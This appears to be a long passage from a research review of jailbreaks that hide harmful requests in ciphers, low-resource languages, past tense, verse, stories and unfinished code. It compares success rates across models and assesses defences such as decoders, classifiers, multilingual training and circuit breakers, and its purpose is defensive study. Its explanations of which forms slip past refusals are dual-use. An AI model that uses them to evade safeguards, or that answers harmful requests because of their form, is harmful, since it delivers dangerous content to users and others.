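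In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 in ROT13. It answered 5, refused 7 and gave unclear responses to the other 20. It answered more than twice as many requests in Base64, but that doesn't show that its safety training covered ROT13 better, because most of the ROT13 responses were unclear rather than refusals. Harmful answers made up 42% of the 12 clear ROT13 responses, compared with 34% for Base64.

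Wei and colleagues suggested that a future GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13 reliably and so gain a new weakness. In tests by Handa and colleagues, GPT-5 did decode 80% of the ROT13 requests, but it answered none of them. Once a model can read a cipher, it has to refuse harmful requests that it previously would not have understood, which models sometimes manage to do.

Huang and colleagues tested models with gradually harder ciphers, from ones the models could handle to ones they could not. They sorted failed attempts into standard refusals, incoherent text and short, useless replies. With the easiest ciphers, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini understood the request and mostly refused. As the ciphers became harder, refusals fell towards zero and harmful answers increased. With the hardest ciphers, the models produced gibberish and the attack success rate fell to zero. Attacks worked best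 with ciphers of intermediate difficulty, and stronger models could handle harder ciphers. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) describes a similar shift within a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more vulnerable to layered ciphers with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

Huang and colleagues attribute the peak to overload, arguing that a model translating a difficult cipher has less capacity left to recognize harmful content. As ciphers get harder, it therefore stops refusing before it loses the ability to answer. Under mismatched generalization, the failure would instead come from missing training examples. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since greater capability should reduce overload, whereas missing examples require broader safety training. GPT-5's low scores are consistent with both, because OpenAI may have improved the model's ability as well as its training.

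### Telling incomprehension from refusal

The simplest way to find out why a model gave no harmful answer is to send it a harmless request in the same form. Wei and colleagues did this for every attack they tested, using one harmless request. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer it in Base64, which confirmed that the model did not understand the encoding. Claude v1.3 refused it when it came with a role-play attack, so in that case the model was rejecting the form regardless of the content.

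One request is a weak control. Handa and colleagues built a larger one, CipherBench, from 240 harmless sentences in ten ciphers, and measured how often five models recovered the original. On average, the models decoded about 36% of sentences in common ciphers and 22% in invented ones. Decoding rates fell by 79% on average when random characters replaced the words, so the models were evidently using their knowledge of English to guess the text instead of applying the rule letter by letter. They also decoded short sentences more easily than long ones. A harmless control therefore has to resemble the harmful requests in length and wording to give an accurate measure of what the model can read.

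A model could still pass this test just by rejecting any cipher that contains an alarming word. To check for this, Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 harmful requests as harmless ones that kept the alarming words. For example, a question about poisoning food became one about neutralizing a poison. GPT-5 handled these best of the models they tested, so its 0% probably reflects a judgment about content.

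In the next table, the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 2 come from Yuan and colleagues, who had people judge whether the replies made sense. The other figures come from Handa and colleagues, who counted correctly decoded requests.

| Model | Form of request | Understood | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Caesar cipher | 0% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | Caesar cipher | 94% | 73% |
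| Claude 2 | ASCII | 96% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ROT13 | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Best layered variant | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | ROT13 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Best layered variant | 78% | 8% |

Claude 2 is an early example of a model that could read a code but did not answer in it. GPT-4o read Base64 perfectly but refused most of the harmful requests written in it, probably because developers had known about Base64 attacks for over a year.

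Llama 3.1 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, seems to have answered enciphered requests that it could not read. Handa and colleagues found that models often recover part of a sentence, which can be enough to convey its meaning. They also added a sentence to every request to encourage the model to answer. With that sentence added, Llama answered 48% of harmful requests in plain English and 28% in cipher. The cipher therefore reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama answered, although comparing the 28% with zero would suggest the opposite.

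### Whether the answers are any use

An answer can be on topic and still be wrong. The loss of quality matters especially for ciphers, because the model has to decode the request, work out an answer and perhaps encode it again. If the answers were always poor, developers could worry less about this kind of attack.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, devised a way to measure the loss. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They did this by instruction, by further training, or by rewording sums to be about things like bombs. They then applied a jailbreak and counted correct answers, leaving out any questions that the model still refused. The jailbreak tax is

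(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it.

A fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusals. For most attacks on Llama 3.1, the tax stayed similarly high as model size increased from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

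In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the opposite trend, with more capable models losing less performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless biology questions from five tests. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

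The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because none of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues used was a cipher. Their highest taxes came from attacks in which another AI model rewrites the prompt. A rewrite can lose or confuse part of the question, and a stronger target model cannot recover what was lost. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a model that decodes better should answer better. Zhu and colleagues found direct evidence for this in transcripts from three Claude models, where success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could also read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of the tax on weaker models therefore came from their failure to decode the ciphers, which is the capability threshold measured in a different way.

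The tax still averaged 21.8% over all the models on questions that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary trial, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on an agentic task, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models reason badly when they write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A model that reasons in plain English and encodes only its final answer would avoid most of that loss.

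Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on poor answers when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right for questions of fact, where the strongest models' answers get almost no worse. On long technical projects, the drop in quality may still hinder an attacker, but the only evidence so far is one early trial, and the trend for ciphers suggests that this protection will shrink. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

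### Decoding before checking

The most direct defense against an encoding is to undo it and check the result. A decoder looks for text that might be encoded, tries each decoding method it has, and passes any output that looks like language to the classifier along with the original. This works well on a single known encoding, takes almost no computation, and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

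Suppose someone writes "Where is the library?" in ROT13 and then puts the result into Base64. This gives

SnVyZXIgdmYgZ3VyIHl2b2VuZWw/

A decoder that undoes the Base64 gets "Jurer vf gur yvoenel?" and must detect that the text is still encoded, then keep trying methods until the text is readable or it reaches a limit. A computer can feasibly try combinations of a few layers, and many combinations fail at the first step because the text contains characters that the encoding does not use. However, trying more layers does not help with an encoding that is not on the decoder's list of methods.

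A language model can be a more flexible decoder because it can read an explanation of a new cipher and apply it. However, it has to decode at least as well as the model it protects.

A perplexity filter does not try to read the text. It uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is. If the model gives the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, the perplexity is

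(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary English scores low and most enciphered text scores much higher, so a perplexity filter can catch a cipher nobody has seen before. The filter may miss a short enciphered passage in a long message, because the score is averaged over all the tokens. If 950 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 50 have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole message scores only about 24. Scoring the message in short stretches solves this problem.

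A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. This includes computer code, chemical names, passwords and Base64 files, which people send for good reasons. The filter needs no list of ciphers, but a developer has to exempt these forms or accept many false alarms. Each exemption lets through harmful requests in the same form. The filter also gives no protection against harmful requests disguised in fluent prose.

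In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the request in plain words before the main model receives it. This can break attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. When the rewriting model decodes a cipher, a classifier can check the plain version. Otherwise, it may pass the cipher on unchanged, or garble it and spoil harmless requests too. Paraphrasing therefore covers only the forms that the rewriting model can read, and it adds a small risk of changing what an ordinary user meant.

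### Classifiers tested on ciphers

Huang and colleagues tested a more general defense against their random ciphers. They placed one classifier before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another after it, and gave both the whole conversation, including the explanation of the cipher. Without classifiers, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of harmful requests within six attempts. They also sent 100 harmless requests in the same ciphers.

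| Model used as classifier | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 percentage points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 percentage points | 0% |

The Sonnet classifiers stopped few attacks, even though they were as capable as the model they protected and tripled the cost of each request. This supports the suspicion that safety-capability parity is not enough. A model that can decode a request may not do so when asked only whether the conversation is safe. Instructing the classifiers to write out a translation first might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

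The 96% figure for Haiku, which Huang and colleagues dismiss as over-refusal, applies only to harmless requests in an invented cipher. Ordinary users rarely send such requests, so a service that could reliably recognize these conversations could block them all with little inconvenience to its users. Recognition seems feasible for these attacks because each prompt had to teach the cipher, which took tens of thousands of tokens. It would be harder if a model could learn a cipher from a short explanation, or if an attacker had already taught it the cipher by fine-tuning (further training on the attacker's own examples).

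Purpose-built classifiers have done better. Zhu and colleagues applied each of their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests, sent the results to three Claude models, and checked the exchanges with Anthropic's current exchange classifier. Most of the jailbreaks, including ciphers, got almost nothing past it. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of exchanges past the classifier, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Those rates may overstate the danger, because an exchange also counted as getting past if the model refused or produced nonsense. The only method that combined high evasion with good answers was an automated adaptive attack rather than a cipher.

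These results are the best recent evidence that a classifier can handle many ciphers at once, but they do not show how it would handle a new one. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from people Anthropic had invited to attack its safeguards, either as expert testers or through a bug bounty, a program that pays for reported weaknesses. Anthropic therefore knew about those ciphers before it ran the test and could have trained the classifier on them. To test how a classifier handles an unfamiliar cipher, the developer would have to keep that cipher out of training.

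## Experiments with rare languages, verse and other readable forms

A request in Zulu or in rhyming couplets needs no decoding, so the safeguards only have to recognize its meaning. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether they do, first with translations and later with poems, stories, unfinished computer programs and changes of tense.

### Low-resource languages in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 requests in AdvBench into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows the results for English and the four low-resource languages.

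| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages would have got an answer to 79% of the requests, close to the 84% expected if GPT-4's failures in the four languages had been unrelated. A refusal in Zulu was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would refuse the same request in Scottish Gaelic. The combined success rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Thai and Hebrew, and 11% for four with plenty.

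The low rates for Hmong and Guarani illustrate the capability threshold, because GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request. It also misread some requests, taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. Even its clear answers were less detailed than those a role-play attack produced in English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues published similar findings the same month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They distinguished users who write in another language from attackers who also add a malicious instruction. Under deliberate attack, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. These figures measure the language and the instruction together, so they don't show how much the language contributed.

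### Translation on newer models

Translation alone is now much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven such models, most from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language had no statistically significant effect on whether answers were harmful, but a test with 47 requests could easily miss a modest effect.

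Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. That figure is very close to the average for deliberate attacks, so it probably comes from prompts that included the malicious instruction, which Marx and Dunaiski left out of their test. The 53% that Yong and colleagues reported for Zulu is a fairer comparison, and Marx and Dunaiski's results are still much lower.

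A bigger study suggests that the gap between languages has closed only for plain requests. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages, using AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied set. They also combined the requests with two published attacks, a prompt template that discourages refusals and a method that rewrites requests as logical formulas. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that produced unsafe answers from four of the models.

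| Model | Plain, English | Plain, worst language | Template, English | Template, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% (Bengali) | 15% | 82% (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 6% (English, Swahili) | 0% | 47.5% (Swahili) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 54% (Bengali) | 94.5% | 98% (German) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 47.5% (Telugu) | 99% | 99% (English) |

The small open models still answered far more plain requests in low-resource languages than in English. On the two commercial models, the difference appeared only under attack. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the template completely in English but gave unsafe answers to 44% of the requests in Turkish and 45% in Chinese. Chinese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't be the whole explanation. More probably, the model had learned to recognize this kind of trick mainly in English.

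Atil and colleagues conclude that well-resourced languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable under attack, perhaps because models understand the attacks better in those languages. Their average rankings support this, but the template results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly show the opposite.

Marx and Dunaiski also translated 55 conversations in which people had led a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The conversations succeeded 53% to 84% of the time in English, depending on the model, and 42% to 71% in Swahili, so the conversation mattered more than the language. When native speakers corrected the translations and adapted the messages to the model's replies, success rose by 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu and 20 in Afrikaans. It also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from adapting the messages,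 although Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether the attack works.

### What happens inside the model

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for the cause in the activations of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. They sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available. They also paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same length and structure. For example, they matched a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace.

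They altered each pair in four ways. For standard translation, they translated the whole request, and for code-switching, they translated only the words that differed between the twins. For transliteration, they wrote the translation in another script. For "translationese", they translated the request, translated it back into English and then translated it again.

With standard translation, Llama answered about 8% of harmful requests in the first tier and over 70% in the third and fourth. Results for code-switching varied least between tiers. Translationese was often more effective than a single translation. On Aya in Korean, it raised the success rate from 14% to 51%. A model's refusals can evidently depend on small differences in wording within one language.

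To explain the pattern, Ifebi and colleagues separated two steps, recognizing harm and refusing. They treated the model's activations at the end of a prompt as a vector h and computed a refusal direction r from English prompts:

r = (mean h for refused requests − mean h for answered requests) ÷ the length of that difference.

In their account, the model refuses when r · h, which measures how far h extends along that direction, exceeds a threshold. They also trained probes to distinguish the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

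In the first three tiers, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, yet the models answered many of the harmful requests in the third tier. The activations therefore encoded that these requests were harmful, but this did not move them far enough towards refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' scores fell close to 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests that the models had largely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

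The direction of the harm signal also differed between languages. Its angle from the English direction was 40° to 65° in first-tier languages and 85° to 90° in fourth-tier ones. A signal measured at an angle θ to its own direction keeps only cos θ of its strength, which is 77% at 40°, 42% at 65° and 9% at 85°. Developers use probes as safeguards, and a probe trained only on English would probably miss most of the signal in the rarest languages.

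The account fits the data, but Ifebi and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether refusals returned. The correlation between the two signals was also inconsistent, negative on Llama and Aya but positive on Qwen. Their main activation measurements used only standard translation, so their explanation that code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language is a conjecture.

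The success rates may also be inflated, because the automatic judge counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, and the coherence check considered language and length rather than relevance. Llama's 100% in Yoruba may therefore include many useless replies, particularly if the model could not tell a request for violence from its peaceful counterpart.

With transliterated prompts, the attack success rate reached 99% for Korean on Llama, which Ifebi and colleagues attribute to the change of script. On Qwen, it fell from 90% to zero for Scottish Gaelic, even though Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet and the prompts should have changed very little. An error in preparing or scoring those prompts seems at least as likely as a real effect.

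### Ciphers in three languages

*Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combined ciphers with a change of language. The study used 1,000 requests about violence, self-harm and drugs in English, Spanish and Hindi, with the Hindi spelled in Latin letters. One cipher shuffled the letters within each word, and the other replaced letters with emoji. The article appeared in May 2026, but its data come from GPT-4 in April 2024.

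| Language | Shuffled letters | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63.3% | 69.9% |
| Spanish | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 87.3% | 78.7% |

Without a cipher, fewer than 5% of a smaller set of requests succeeded in any of the three languages. When the letters were shuffled, GPT-4 refused 34% of requests in English and only 5% in Hindi. The difference between languages was barely visible in plain text but became large in cipher, as it did when Atil and colleagues added a jailbreak template.

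Each prompt also contained 15 worked examples. If these included harmful answers, they may account for part of the effect, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The Hindi requests differed from the English ones in spelling conventions as well as language, and Joshi and colleagues did not test Hindi in its usual script. It is also unclear how rare Hindi is, since Joshi and colleagues call it low-resource, Ifebi and colleagues put it in the third of four tiers, and Yong and colleagues counted it as high-resource.

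### Past tense and verse

Attackers can also change a request's form while keeping it in English. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about the past, much as "How do I bake bread?" might become "How did people bake bread?" GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests but, according to an automatic judge, 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewordings of each. Future-tense rewordings worked less well.

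In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from the MLCommons benchmark into poems. Across 25 models from nine companies, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the original prose to 43% for the poems. It rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's and from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's.

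The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time. These poems are weaker evidence because they had no matching prose versions and each one changes a model's score by five percentage points. The 1,200 pairs avoid both problems, but they represent only one model's style of poetry.

Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people labelled 600 answers as a check. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them had written the 1,200 poems. The judges could count willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so the rates do not measure how useful the answers were. The tests did not include the separate filters that a company might place around its model.

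Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, investigated which feature of a poem gets past a model's refusals. Using Qwen3-14B, they added and removed features such as rhyme, meter and metaphor in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing rhyme turned five of the 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but in those cases fitting the rhyme had also meant replacing alarming words. In a direct test of vocabulary, only swapping explicitly harmful words between the poems and the prose consistently changed the outcome.

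They concluded that no single device was responsible and that the poems worked by accumulating irregularities and avoiding familiar danger words. This makes verse look similar to Karne's indirect questions, which contained no poetry. However, the sample is small, and the poems in their larger dataset were on average more than three times as long as the prose, so length may have contributed.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's attention patterns, which record how much weight it gives each part of the prompt. The classifiers easily separated poems from prose but were much worse at predicting which poems would get an unsafe answer. The model evidently detected the poetic form without connecting it to the harmful content. If so, training it to refuse harmful poems could make it more likely to refuse poems in general, and a developer would need to test harmless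 poems as well.

### Stories

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful material in 40 short science-fiction stories and asked 26 models for a structural analysis of the plot. They report that the models gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time. The table compares some of those models on prose, verse and stories.

| Model | Prose requests | Same requests in verse | 20 handmade poems | 40 stories |
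|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 10% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 67% | 100% | 86% |

The models that resisted poems best were much worse at resisting stories. GPT-5 nano, for instance, gave unsafe answers to none of the handmade poems but to 38% of the stories.

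The comparison is imperfect because the story prompts already contained some of the harmful procedure. A model's response could be labeled unsafe partly for repeating or expanding that material, which would help the attacker less than an answer from scratch. The paper also describes its main figure, 71.3%, as the result for all 40 stories in one place and for the ten most effective prompts in others. If the second description is right, the average across all 40 stories is lower.

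### Unfinished programs

Computer code is another readable form. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) embedded harmful requests in incomplete programs and asked models to finish them. An attacking model wrote each program and revised it after a failure, up to five times. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the attack succeeded 96.25% of the time on average across eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the first attempts, 75.5% succeeded.

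GPT-5-chat judged the answers, although it was also one of the models under attack. It agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on a separate set of 300 answers. The sample was small, and results for individual models varied between request sets. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered 90% of the AdvBench requests but 74% of 70 requests from HarmBench. Liang and colleagues also report that 97% of the programs from successful attacks ran without errors, which shows that those programs were working code but not that they did what the attacker wanted.

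They attribute the results to mismatched generalization, which they call "safety generalization lag" in the case of code, but their tests suggest this is only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o, the unfinished program succeeded 36% of the time on its own and 90% with the full surrounding instructions. Removing only the wording that discouraged refusals cut the rate from 90% to 32%. The attack therefore combines an unfamiliar form with the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

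### Translating requests before checking them

A translator placed before the input classifier does for harmful requests in other languages what a decoder does for encoded ones. Translation is cheap, with Google charging two cents per 1,000 characters and covering 77 low-resource languages in 2023, according to Yong and colleagues. An attacker who relies on a public translation service can use only languages that the defender can translate with the same service.

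Translation can also lose meaning that the classifier needs. Marx and Dunaiski translated conversations into each language and back, then measured the overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.67 for Afrikaans and 0.48 for Xhosa. A defender translates only once and so should lose less, but errors will still be most common in the languages where the model's refusals are weakest. A mistranslation can also make a harmless request look dangerous.

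Whether to translate depends on the classifier. Ifebi and colleagues translated answers into English because their judge was less reliable in other languages, but Atil and colleagues found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o judged answers more accurately in the original language. A sensible system could check both versions and block a request if either looked harmful, though this would cause more false alarms. It would also have to recognize mixed languages and unusual spellings before it could translate them. These steps don't help with verse, because a faithful translation of a poem contains the same metaphors.

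### Multilingual safety training

Developers can instead add harmful requests in many languages to safety training. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on automatically generated examples in several languages and substantially reduced its unsafe output. The approach works best in languages where the model already represents harm clearly. In Ifebi and colleagues' tests, the main refusal direction from English also separated harmful from harmless requests in most other languages, so strengthening it might help in many of them at once. It barely separated the two kinds of request in fourth-tier languages, where a model would first have to learn to recognize harm.

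Developers may also need to repeat safety training whenever a model learns more of a language. Ifebi and colleagues cite Upadhayay and Behzadan, who found that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless text in a new low-resource language undid its refusals. A developer who improves a model's Zulu without adding safety examples could therefore make the model less safe.

### Training on the newly found form

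Once researchers publish a new form of attack, developers can add examples of it to a model's training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests reworded in the past tense and found that it could learn to refuse them. Changing the tense is a simple, uniform edit, so it should be easier to learn than most other forms of attack.

For code, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 of their attack prompts and 100 harmless programs, then attacked it with different harmful requests in the same form. The table compares this defense with others.

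| Defense | Models tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the attack | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 62% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 8% |
| Removing comments from code | GPT-4o and two Llama models | 90–98% | 20–26% |
| Perplexity filter | All eight | 90–100% | 84–100% |
| Llama Guard, a small classifier | All eight | 90–100% | 76–92% |
| GPT-4o as a separate checker | All eight | 90–100% | 4–14% |

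The fall from 90% to 62% understates the effect of fine-tuning if the attacker again had five attempts. If the attempts were independent, those rates would correspond to about 37% and 18% per attempt, so fine-tuning would have roughly halved each attempt's chance of success. However, an attacker willing to make five attempts would still usually succeed.

Circuit breakers, which train a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal activations, did much better. They target the content rather than the form of the request, which may be why they also worked on code. Removing comments worked because this attack puts much of its meaning in them, but programmers often need a model to read their comments. The perplexity filter did little against such well-formed text.

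GPT-4o answered 90% of these requests when it received them directly, but only 12% succeeded when a separate GPT-4o checker screened them first, so the model could evidently recognize the harm when that was its only task. Huang and colleagues saw much less benefit when they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check requests in cipher, perhaps because the checker had to decode those requests, whereas these were already readable. Liang and colleagues' comparison covers only attacks, so it does not show how many harmless programs the checker or the circuit breakers would have blocked.

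### Whether a repair carries over

Repairing a model's safety in one language may also improve it in others. Ifebi and colleagues cite Poppi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning that damages safety in one language also damages it in others, so refusal seems to rely on some of the same mechanisms across languages.

In practice, the transfer is uneven. Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to the jailbreak template in English did not extend to Turkish or Chinese. Atil and colleagues also tried a defense that prompts a model to check its own answer. On GPT-4o under the same template, the check cut unsafe answers from 15% to about 0.5% in English and from 82% to 25% in Bengali. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, it more than doubled the rate of unsafe answers to plain English requests.

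The evidence on genres is more limited. GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted harmful requests written as poems better than those written as stories, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the models' training included harmful poems. None of these experiments trained a model on one genre and tested it on another, which would show more directly whether resistance carries over between genres.

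Atil and colleagues ran such a test on answers. They trained a small output classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests in all ten languages, then tested it on answers that the two jailbreaks had produced from all six models. For the template, the best version caught 89% of the bad answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were bad. For logical formulas, it caught 99%, and 78% of the answers it flagged were bad. These figures somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Atil and colleagues picked the best of 18 versions by their test scores and counted invalid answers as bad. The classifier was less accurate on the other five models' answers to plain requests, where only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad, perhaps because the jailbreaks had made the models' answers more alike.

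## Tests on attack types left out of a defense's training

Researchers can measure how well any defense handles unfamiliar forms of request by using the design that Atil and colleagues used to test their classifier. They sort known attacks into families, train the defense on some families, test it on the others, and compare the error rates for the two groups.

Suppose a classifier trained on Base64, role play and translated requests misses 3% of new requests in those forms but 40% of requests in verse, a form left out of its training. A more common test randomly splits the prompts of every attack type between training and testing. That test would show only error rates close to 3%, because every form in it would also appear in the training data.

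Verse could be hard to classify even for a system trained on it, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of a gap like this. If the classifier still missed 30% after training on verse, leaving verse out would explain only 10 of the 40 points. Researchers also have to set the classifier's threshold before they see results for the new family. Otherwise they could lower it until the classifier caught the new attacks, which would also cause more false alarms.

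### Origins in image recognition

Small changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make an image classifier mislabel it. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate such altered pictures and train the classifier to label them correctly. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, examined whether this protection extends to other kinds of alteration, such as simulated fog or snow. Their score allows for the difficulty of each attack:

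100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) ÷ (accuracy of a model trained against that attack),

with both accuracies added up over several strengths of the attack. A model that labels 30% of foggy pictures correctly, where a model trained on fog manages 60%, scores 50. They found that the defenses of the time gave little protection against attacks absent from their training.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations instead of its input. If g is the first part of the network and h the rest, training looks for the weights that minimize the average of

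max L(h(g(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is an input, y the correct output and L a measure of error. For each input, the procedure finds the change δ to the activations, no larger than ε, that increases L the most. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct output despite that change.

Many different prompts may push the activations in similar directions, so training against those directions could protect against prompts nobody has written. Casper and colleagues tested this method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, both against new attacks and on unaltered data. Protection isn't guaranteed, because an unfamiliar prompt may move the activations further than ε. Circuit breakers, which also work on activations, worked well against the unfinished programs in Liang and colleagues'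 tests, so the general approach seems to help with language models.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of teaching the text of safety rules to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most safety training instead shows a model examples of good and bad responses and leaves it to infer the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a request and the relevant safety rules, and the model reasons about the rules and answers. A second model that has access to the rules filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the filtered examples, so that it learns to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. OpenAI improves the reasoning further with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score the answers.

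In OpenAI's example, its o1 model receives a request encoded in ROT13, with an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies it as an attempted trick and reviews the rules, then refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 refused more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and leading models from other companies.

In the accompanying research paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues removed all encoded and non-English examples from the safety training. The resulting model handled harmful requests in those forms about as well as a model trained on the full data. This directly tests mismatched generalization, which would lead one to expect the model trained without those examples to be clearly less safe.

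The likely reason is that the reasoning step turns an unfamiliar form into a familiar one. Once the model has written the ROT13 request in English, its English safety training applies. This would also explain why GPT-5 could read ROT13 but didn't answer harmful requests written in it, although OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on ciphers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to layered ciphers with its reasoning mode on, so the model also has to use its reasoning to consider whether it should answer.

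The result probably applies less to verse and stories. A decoded cipher is plain text, but a poem has no single plain version, and the model may have no reason to look for one. Guan and colleagues also left other kinds of jailbreak in the training data, so the model had been trained on attempts to trick it, though not in code or in other languages.

### Probes on unseen ciphers

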